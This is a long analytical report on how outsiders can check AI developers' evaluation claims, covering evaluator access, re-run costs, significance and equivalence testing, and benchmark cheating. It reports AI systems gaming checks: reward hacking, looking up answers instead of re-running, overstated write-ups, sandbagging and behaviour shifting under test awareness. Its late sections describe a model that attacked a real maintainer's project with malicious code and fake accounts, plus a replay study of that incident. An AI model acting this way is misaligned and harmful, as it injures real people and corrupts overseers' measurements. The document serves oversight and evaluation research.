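The embedded evaluators have negotiated better terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Each agreement still lets the developer withhold evidence, but the evaluator can tell readers that some is missing.

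| Agreement | What the developer can keep out of print | What the evaluator can disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether important findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
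| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on unreleased models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

"Non-public information" covers much more than the specific interests in the Forum's letter. It includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, since there would otherwise be little reason to embed one.

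The first major report under these terms shows how much a company may remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

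Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Another evaluator might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and the public cannot judge which interpretation is better.

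Transluce's agreement has a different gap. Transluce can study an unreleased model but can publish results only on released ones, so its public report could not include a finding that the unreleased model behaved worse. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on the finding, but readers would have to wait for OpenAI to release the model or disclose the problem.

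### When employees are the source

Von Arx told NPR that a developer's employees reveal an evaluator's blind spots, and she objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's staff. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

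Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections. But if OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's account of a serious problem and Apollo can't get the records, the public may not hear about it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

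Employees who fear for their jobs may also hesitate to speak to an evaluator, even one invited onto the premises. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid conversations with staff, but the letter's condition against retaliation protects only the evaluators.

### Trusting the evaluator

Embedded evaluators can check claims that no outside re-run can settle, such as what training rewarded or how a model behaved inside the company. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents that began earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An outsider running a benchmark through a public account can't examine those procedures.

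Readers can't repeat work that depends on access granted by the developer. When Mavrin published a reconstruction of gpt-oss-20b's tools, anyone who doubted the result could download the model and try it. Someone who doubts METR's conclusions about Anthropic would need Anthropic's permission to look at the same evidence. Readers still have to trust someone, but now it is an evaluator whose access the developer can end, rather than the developer itself. That is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent.

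Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Six people with full access to a company could still choose a weak test or misread the results.

Readers would have more evidence if two independent evaluators checked the same claim, as two teams did in the Eve study. The Forum asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has admitted four but mostly gave them different questions, so readers may seldom get two answers to the same question. An inexpensive improvement would be for a second organisation to examine a random sample of the first one's evidence without knowing its conclusions.

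Evaluators could also publish whatever part of their work runs on a released model, including the test code and settings. If outsiders got the same results on that part, they would have more reason to trust the evaluator's methods on the rest. An evaluator could still be less careful with the confidential records than with the public test, but readers could check more than they can with a redacted report.

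### Legal rights of access

The agreements described so far are voluntary. Two laws refer to developers' safety policies, but the provisions that Stelling and colleagues describe don't give ordinary outsiders the right to run tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their policies, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. A developer that promised access to outside testers in its policy might be fined for breaking that promise. But the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

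A government could also evaluate the models itself, but OpenAI has resisted public oversight. According to Faisal's summary, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. The argument about expertise has some merit, because a government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The argument for voluntary hosting is weaker while OpenAI and Apollo disagree publicly about what Apollo may see. Government evaluators with a legal right of entry would not need the developer's consent, much as the Eve teams did not need the original authors' consent. The public would still depend on what the government chose to publish.

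## Automating the re-run and what it costs

Even with access to a model, an outsider needs money and staff to test it. Roper and colleagues argue that people will never re-test more than a small fraction of published biology, so automation is the only feasible way to check more. AI tests need no robot because they run on computers, but parts of the job still take human time.

### The price of a statement and the price of a paper

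The two Eve teams tested 74 statements in about 18 months, or roughly four a month. Roper and colleagues estimate that a more automated laboratory could test the rest of the 35,925 statements in five years for about US$10 million, or US$278 each. That would be nearly 600 a month, about 145 times the teams' rate. Roper and colleagues do not report what the 74 tests cost.

The estimate looks optimistic. By the study's own filters, only about a quarter of the statements describe gene expression, and about 6% involve a compound known to be for sale. Many of the rest would need other kinds of experiment, and Roper and colleagues list sourcing compounds among the main costs.

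They contrast their figure of US$278 with US$52,574 per completed paper in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, about 189 times as much. The project's own account gives roughly that sum for each experiment, so a whole paper may have cost more. But the two figures cover different work. The project's researchers made close copies of a paper's main experiments by hand, each with its own protocol. The US$278 would pay for testing one sentence-sized finding with a procedure that thousands of other findings share. That figure is also a forecast, whereas the project had already spent its money. If a paper's main result is that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, Eve's test can't check it.

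The same difference affects AI re-runs. An outsider can build one standard set-up and use it to test many models, while closely copying the original set-up may take weeks of work for a single score.

### Which stages still need people

| Stage | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | Collect scores and flag missing settings | Choose a reading when the wording is ambiguous |
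| Rebuild the set-up | Install programs, repair old code and run published scripts | Decide how to fill gaps in the description |
| Run the test | Nearly everything | Set the budget and deal with faults in the equipment |
| Grade the answers | Apply a benchmark's tests or a written rubric | Check disputed grades and faulty tasks |
| Read the transcripts | Flag suspicious steps | Check the flags and read a sample of the rest |
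| Interpret the result | Draft a report | Decide what the result means for the claim |

Running the test is the most automated stage. Gupta and colleagues collected 153,990 task attempts for their study of one scaffold, far more than people could have supervised one by one.

### A test framework as the standard protocol

Roper and colleagues hoped for laboratories where scientists could share protocols the way people share computer code. AI evaluators can already do this, because their protocol is code. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is one open framework for AI evaluations. Simple Strands Agent, the scaffold that Gupta and colleagues built, is another open, shared protocol.

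1. The software turns the task into a prompt and opens a container, so that the model's commands can't affect other work.
2. An adapter translates between the common format and the one that the model's provider uses.
3. When the model asks for a tool, the software runs the command in the container and adds the output to the conversation.
4. This loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Small programs called hooks enforce the limits, discard malformed tool calls and shorten the conversation when it grows too long.
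5. The software extracts the model's changes. For the SWE-bench benchmarks, it then applies them in a fresh container and runs the hidden tests there.

Every run produces a full transcript and a record of tokens and timing. Gupta and colleagues also set a rule that breakdowns count as failures, even when the equipment caused them. Otherwise, a tester could raise a score by leaving out inconvenient attempts.

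The same code can produce different scores under different conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gupta and colleagues found that removing the memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points, and that the speed of the servers running the model could change scores by a similar amount. An outsider therefore has to describe the machines as well as publish the code, much as a biologist has to name the strain of cells.

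### Agents that re-run published work

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can repeat a paper's computations. In its hardest version, the agent receives the paper's code, data and README file, and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version. Several other agents solved 97.4%. The scaffold still mattered, as GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% in Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

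These scores overstate how well agents would do on an arbitrary paper. The tasks come from papers whose code was already known to run, a bias that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. Repeating a calculation on old data is also not a re-run in the sense used here. But when the code is an AI benchmark, running it makes the model answer again, so an agent with the same skill can carry out a new test.

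An agent assigned to re-run a study could look up the published result instead. When GPT-5.4, working in CORE-Agent, found that the links to a paper's data were broken, it didn't repair them but searched the web for the paper's reported results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. If it had picked the right number, its answer would have matched the paper even though it hadn't re-run anything.

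A test can guard against this by hiding the answer. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks based on 100 papers, in which an agent has to regenerate a missing figure by running the experiments, and only the judge sees the original. Someone checking a developer's claim could likewise withhold the published score from the agent and block web searches that would reveal it.

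Agents also save time when people work with them. Nadgir and colleagues had five members of their team reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. The study measured speed and did not establish whether the reproduced results were correct.

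### Following a procedure and inventing one

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The graders rejected both agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

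The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault, in the scaffold. But the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-made datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Still, an agent that works this way could easily make a weak attempt to reproduce a developer's claim and then report that the claim had failed.

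*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower problem set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

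Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' code and logs and found no significant cheating of this kind. The difference may be that Epoch AI's agents had a numerical target to beat. A re-run also has such a target, the developer's published score, which is another reason to hide that score from the agents.

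Epoch AI's follow-up tests come closer to re-running a method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training, and in a separate test Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. This suggests that an agent can fail to reproduce a sound method from its description, so a failed attempt alone is weak evidence against the method.

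The contrast with CORE-Bench arises partly because agents are reliable when they start from working code and less so when they have to rebuild a method from prose. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), for example, study the harder case outside AI by having agents reproduce social science results from the methods and data, without the original code. An agent checking a system card is in a similar position when the card names a scaffold that the developer hasn't published.

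Interpretation is harder still to automate. Epoch AI also tried current models on work its own staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These limits may not last. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

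### What one re-run would cost

The cost of using the model is

tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

The last term varies widely. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), 40 construction-finance tasks with five attempts each used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens in total. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the total is $57, or 29 cents per attempt. These rates match the benchmark's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, and *TraceBench* (2026) lists the same rates for Opus 4.6. Most of the input is the earlier conversation, which the scaffold resends at every step. Providers charge a tenth as much for input they have stored, so if nearly all the input were stored, the bill would fall to little more than $12.

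At the other extreme, *Video2World* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build interactive worlds from video, reports about $14 per attempt for Claude Fable 5.1 and about $6 for GPT-6 Astra. Running nine systems once on each of its 222 tasks cost about $9,700.

The estimate below is for an outsider re-running the test behind Anthropic's score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks and which Anthropic ran 15 times. Anthropic did not state its spending per task, so the estimate uses the $14 from *Video2World*. It allows three days for preparation because validating an outsider's result took that long in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It also assumes that staff time costs $100 an hour and that one person reads a tenth of the transcripts, at 15 minutes each.

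| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 66 tasks × 15 attempts × $14 | $13,860 |
| Preparing and checking the set-up | 24 hours × $100 | $2,400 |
| Reading transcripts | 99 transcripts × ¼ hour × $100 | $2,475 |
| Total | | $18,735 |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because Terminal-Bench attempts may cost much more or less than $14. At 29 cents per attempt, model use would cost $287 and nearly all the money would go on staff. At about $5 per attempt, model use and staff would cost the same. The estimate leaves out the machines that host the tasks. It also leaves out any work to reconstruct unpublished settings, which could take longer than everything else combined.

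Running five attempts per task instead of 15 would cut the total to $7,845, but the standard error could grow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. Many testers accept a larger error to save money. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model once, following an earlier computer-use benchmark whose runs cost up to thousands of dollars per model. Other runs cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at about $46,000, an average of $190 per run.

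Another way to save money is to stop an attempt once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts outcomes from the early steps and reports large savings with little change in scores or rankings. This is useful for frequent internal testing, but in a dispute over a few points, a developer could fairly object that the outsider had predicted part of the score instead of measuring it.

### Why falling prices help only partly

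The cost of solving a task has fallen quickly. HAL's page on *Claude Code* lists four runs of the original 45-task CORE-Bench Hard in that scaffold, each with a different Claude model. Opus 4.1 solved 42% of the tasks for $331.79, while the later Opus 4.5 solved 78% for $87.16, a drop from about $17.50 to $2.50 per solved task. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, these figures ignore discounts for stored input, so the actual bills may have been lower.

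An outsider can save money by using a cheaper agent to rebuild a set-up or read transcripts. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% of GPT-5.4 at high effort for roughly 60% less. But the outsider can't substitute a cheaper model for the one under test. Checking a claim about Fable 5.1 requires running Fable 5.1, at its current price and with a budget comparable to the developer's. If developers use each fall in price to give new models longer attempts, checking the newest claims may not get any cheaper.

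### When a developer's model checks the developer

The best agents for this work come from the companies whose claims need checking. If Claude rebuilds the test, grades the answers and reads the transcripts for a claim about Claude, Anthropic's product is involved in every stage. This could bias the check even if nobody at Anthropic intends it, because a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, or may have learned in training to give higher grades to answers in its own style.

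How much this matters depends on the model's role. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label the steps in every developer's transcripts, including Claude's. Lenient labels could distort the account of how models work, but not the scores, which the benchmarks' own tests decided. Nadgir and colleagues used GPT models to look for shortcuts and grading errors, including in runs by GPT agents. People then inspected every task that the software had marked wrong or the GPT models had flagged. A shortcut could still go unnoticed if the GPT models missed it in a task marked correct, because nobody was required to check that task again.

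In the original CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, most of which would have been hard to find before agents became good enough to exploit them.

Agents may also favour whichever reviewer approves of their work. Kirgis and colleagues gave their two agents several AI reviewing tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting that tool on its own and reports that reviewers who could also see the research artifacts found further failures. The outsider should therefore choose the grader before the test and give it the logs as well as the agent's summary.

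Using a competitor's model as the grader avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the competitor benefits from a low score. Two graders from different developers are better, with a person deciding the cases where they disagree. Both graders could still miss the same problems, so a person should also read a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged.

The outsider can measure a grader's reliability by planting known faults. Suppose the outsider inserts shortcuts into 20 transcripts and the grader finds 15 of them. If it also flags 30 genuine shortcuts elsewhere, the best estimate of the total number of genuine shortcuts is 30 / 0.75, or 40, provided that the planted ones are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Running this check separately on transcripts from each developer's models would show whether the grader misses more shortcuts in those from its own developer's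 models. With an open-weight grader, the developer and its critics can also run the same fixed version on the same transcripts.

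## Judging whether the re-run confirms the claim

A re-run almost never gives exactly the published score, so an outsider has to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement. A matching score needs scrutiny too, because both testers may have measured the wrong thing.

### How far apart two scores can be by chance

Take GPQA Diamond, with its 198 science questions, and a model that answers 85% of them correctly. Each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), and the variance of such a result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. Averaging over *n* questions divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the score is

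√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points. If the developer and the outsider each run the test once and their errors are independent, the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √2, or about 3.6 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 7 points. By this test, an outsider who measured 79% would have no grounds for disputing a published 85%.

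But this calculation overstates the uncertainty. Part of the 2.5 points reflects luck in the choice of questions, since another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. Both testers used the same questions, so this luck affects their scores equally and cancels out. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the two runs disagree. Suppose there are 20 of these. If the set-ups are equivalent, each run should be right on about half of them. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is then 4.1%, compared with 11.5% for one at least as uneven as 14 to 6. The outsider can therefore detect a gap of ten questions, or 5.1 points, rather than only gaps of 7 points or more.

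A paired comparison requires the developer's results for each question. If the developer publishes only an average, the outsider can run the test twice and count the questions whose result changes. If 20 change, the difference between two single runs of an unchanged set-up has a standard error of √20 / 198, or 2.3 points. The outsider can use that figure instead of 3.6 if the developer's runs varied about as much.

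Epoch AI used a simpler test when it compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones. It divided each difference by its own standard error, which treats the developer's figure as exact. For GPT-5, this gives (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the developer's figure has an independent error of the same size, the divisor should be 3.1, which gives 0.39. Leaving out the developer's error made the test more likely to find a disagreement, and it still found none. But Epoch AI's standard errors are nearly as large as the formula above gives for a single run, so they seem to include the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Including that variation makes the test less likely to find a disagreement.

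### Why agreement needs a margin

When a test finds no significant difference, the two scores may be equal, or the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart. Epoch AI's largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of 2.8. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −2.7 to 8.3 points, which is compatible with no exaggeration or with an exaggeration of 8 points. An outsider who objects only to gaps of at least 7 points would miss a true exaggeration of 5 points about 70% of the time.

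The eight comparisons together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If their errors are independent and the published scores are as uncertain as Epoch AI's, the average gap of 0.7 points has an interval from about −2 to 3.3. The developers in this sample are therefore unlikely to have exaggerated their scores by 5 points on average, although any one of them might have exaggerated by that much.

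To confirm a published score, an outsider should use an equivalence test. The outsider first sets a margin, which is the largest difference between the published and re-run scores that would not matter to readers. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin in either direction. If it does, the data rule out a true difference larger than the margin, with a 5% risk of error on each side.

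With a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 3.6, the interval extends 5.9 points either way, so even two identical scores would not confirm the claim. If the developer and the outsider each average five runs on the same questions, the standard error in the example above falls from 2.3 points to 1.0. The interval then extends 1.7 points either way, so an observed gap of up to 1.3 points confirms the claim. An equivalence test therefore requires the outsider to collect enough data, whereas an ordinary significance test is easier to pass with a small, noisy re-run, which rarely reveals a disagreement.

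The margin should depend on how people will use the score. If a developer advertises a lead of 4 points over a competitor, a margin of 5 points is too wide to test that claim. If the developer argues that a model is safe because it scores below 50% on a dangerous task, only a higher score in the re-run would matter, and the margin is the gap between the reported score and 50%. The outsider also has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they could choose one that gives the verdict they want.

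### Testing many claims at once

Suppose an outsider tests 50 claims, all of them true, at the 5% level. On average, 2.5 of them will appear false, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each claim to 0.1%. That protects developers from false accusations but makes real exaggerations harder to detect. In the example with 20 disagreements, the split would have to be 18 to 2, a gap of 8.1 points instead of 5.1.

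A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the claims the outsider disputes. The outsider sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/50, the second with 0.05 × 2/50 and so on, then disputes every claim up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.003 and 0.02, and no later one meets its threshold, the outsider disputes the first four claims. Under Bonferroni, the outsider would dispute only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, after which the outsider can re-run the disputed claims with more data.

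Equivalence tests carry the opposite risk, that wrong scores are confirmed by chance. If all 50 scores were wrong by just over the margin, two or three could still be confirmed. Epoch AI mentions no correction for running eight tests, but a correction would have changed nothing because none of the differences was significant.

### What success and failure prove

If luck could explain a model's success at a task, the success does not confirm that the model can do it. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time, whereas no model would write a working attack on a secure server by accident.

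The success rate still matters for judging how serious an ability is. OpenAI recommends reporting both the rate and the expected cost of a success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average. That could be cheap for a criminal, even though 2% looks like a poor score.

If the model fails the disputed task, the outsider can check the set-up with a positive control, a similar task that the model is known to be able to do. If the model also fails the control, the tools or the scaffold are probably broken, and the re-run provides little evidence about the claim. If it passes the control, its failure on the disputed task is stronger evidence.

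A positive control would also have made it easier to interpret the 31 statements for which Eve found no significant change. Testing a drug with a well-established effect on the same gene would have shown whether the experiment could detect a change.

When the claim is that a model cannot do something, how much a failure supports it depends on how hard the tester tried to make the model succeed. If the model fails 60 independent attempts in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate in that set-up is below about 5%. But a rate of 4% would still give an attacker who tried 100 times a 98% chance of at least one success, and a better scaffold might raise the rate. The tester should therefore report the number of attempts, the budget and the elicitation methods along with the failure.

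In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI calls this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models will never do so in real use, because it tested a limited number of scenarios and the models may have behaved differently if they recognised a test.

### Scores that match and are still wrong

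A re-run that copies a faulty test will reproduce the faulty score. OpenAI describes an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. At first, the model's successes implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. People who reviewed its work found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider who used the same tasks and automatic scoring would probably also have got about 13 hours, and might have reported the claim as confirmed.

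The gap was much larger for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure lies outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

Neither way of counting shows how many tasks the model would have solved if it could not cheat. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by a shortcut and fails 30.

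| How the tester treats the 20 shortcuts | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| As successes | 70 |
| Left out of the total | 62.5 |
| As failures | 50 |

The model might have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks without the shortcut, so its true ability could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. To narrow the range, the outsider has to remove the shortcut and run those tasks again, as Gupta and colleagues did when they deleted the later project history from SWE-bench Pro.

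CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. A score is misleading if the model passed the task without using the ability the task was meant to measure. Exploiting such loopholes also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

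CAISI searched its own old test logs with an AI tool and had people check the successful cheating the tool reported. It found two kinds of cheating. One is solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, as when models looked up walkthroughs and answers on the internet during some hacking exercises. The other is grader gaming, where the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. CAISI also cites Scale AI, an evaluation company, which blocked models' access to Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, and found that their performance fell by about 15%.

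An outsider can catch this kind of lookup by reading the transcript, but reading a small sample may not be enough. If a model cheats in 1% of 990 attempts and someone reads 99 transcripts at random, they have about a 35% chance of missing every case. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to search all the transcripts.

Impossible tasks are another way to detect cheating. CAISI describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution existed and any pass had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases. An outsider could mix a few such tasks into a re-run to estimate how much of the score to distrust.

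AI models often try to cheat on tests, but their attempts don't always affect the published score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get round the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. AISI says it reads the transcripts behind all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, though its reviewers could have missed some.

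Contamination through training is harder to spot, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without looking anything up. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. A much lower score on new tasks than on public ones of similar difficulty would suggest memorisation. A re-run on the public tasks alone would match the developer's score whether or not the model had memorised the answers.

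### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem for safety claims. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and the model showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples. It scored 100% on both versions of one task and 99.6% on another, but the same scores in a re-run would not rule out sandbagging in a situation that is harder to recognise as a test.

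A tester can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour by editing its reasoning and letting it continue. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which ordinary testing made the model look better than it was. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

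Comparing samples in which a model mentions a test with samples in which it doesn't would give weaker evidence than editing the reasoning. Models may mention a test more often when the trap is obvious, and the two groups would then differ in more than awareness. But editing the reasoning requires access that the public does not have.

Reading a model's reasoning also misses some of its awareness of being tested. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found spoken signs of this awareness in 0.8% of cases for Mythos Preview, but found unspoken signs in 6.5% when it used tools that examine the model's internal activity. Apollo, which wants deeper access for its own tests, concludes that evaluators without such access should always assume awareness is affecting their results.

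Readers can't tell how much to discount a result just from how often the model was aware of being tested. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

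### Replaying the UK AI Security Institute's incident

Control conditions help to separate such explanations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticised research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) because many of the tests lacked hypotheses and controls. Several researchers replied that the criticism did not apply to all such work, and defended extreme scenarios as a way to show what a model might do. In one, Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. A re-run could confirm that the model resorts to blackmail there, but would not show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

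AISI's investigation of its own security incident took a more controlled approach. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs.

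In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model had called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so one possible explanation was that it attacked because it lacked evidence that they were real.

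*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

1. They stopped the original record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and had the usual software condense the earlier work into a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
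3. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, for example, and another that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise.
4. They let the model continue from the edited summary, while another model invented realistic results for its commands. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

The researchers did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour did not change, though, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. That number fell to 3 of 25 only when the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack.

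These results count against the idea that Mythos 5 merely lacked information. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue with the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models did. For instance, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers also keep such files.

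The replay sometimes changed more than one condition at a time. Each run with fewer than 16 clarifications used a random selection of them, so the results show the effect of having more information but not which piece mattered. The last step came closest to changing only one condition, but the added section also told the model to undo its earlier actions. With 25 runs, the true rate after that instruction could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. The instruction was also in a summary, where a model may give it less weight than in the user's own request.

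The result also depended on the wording of the questions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was.

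| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

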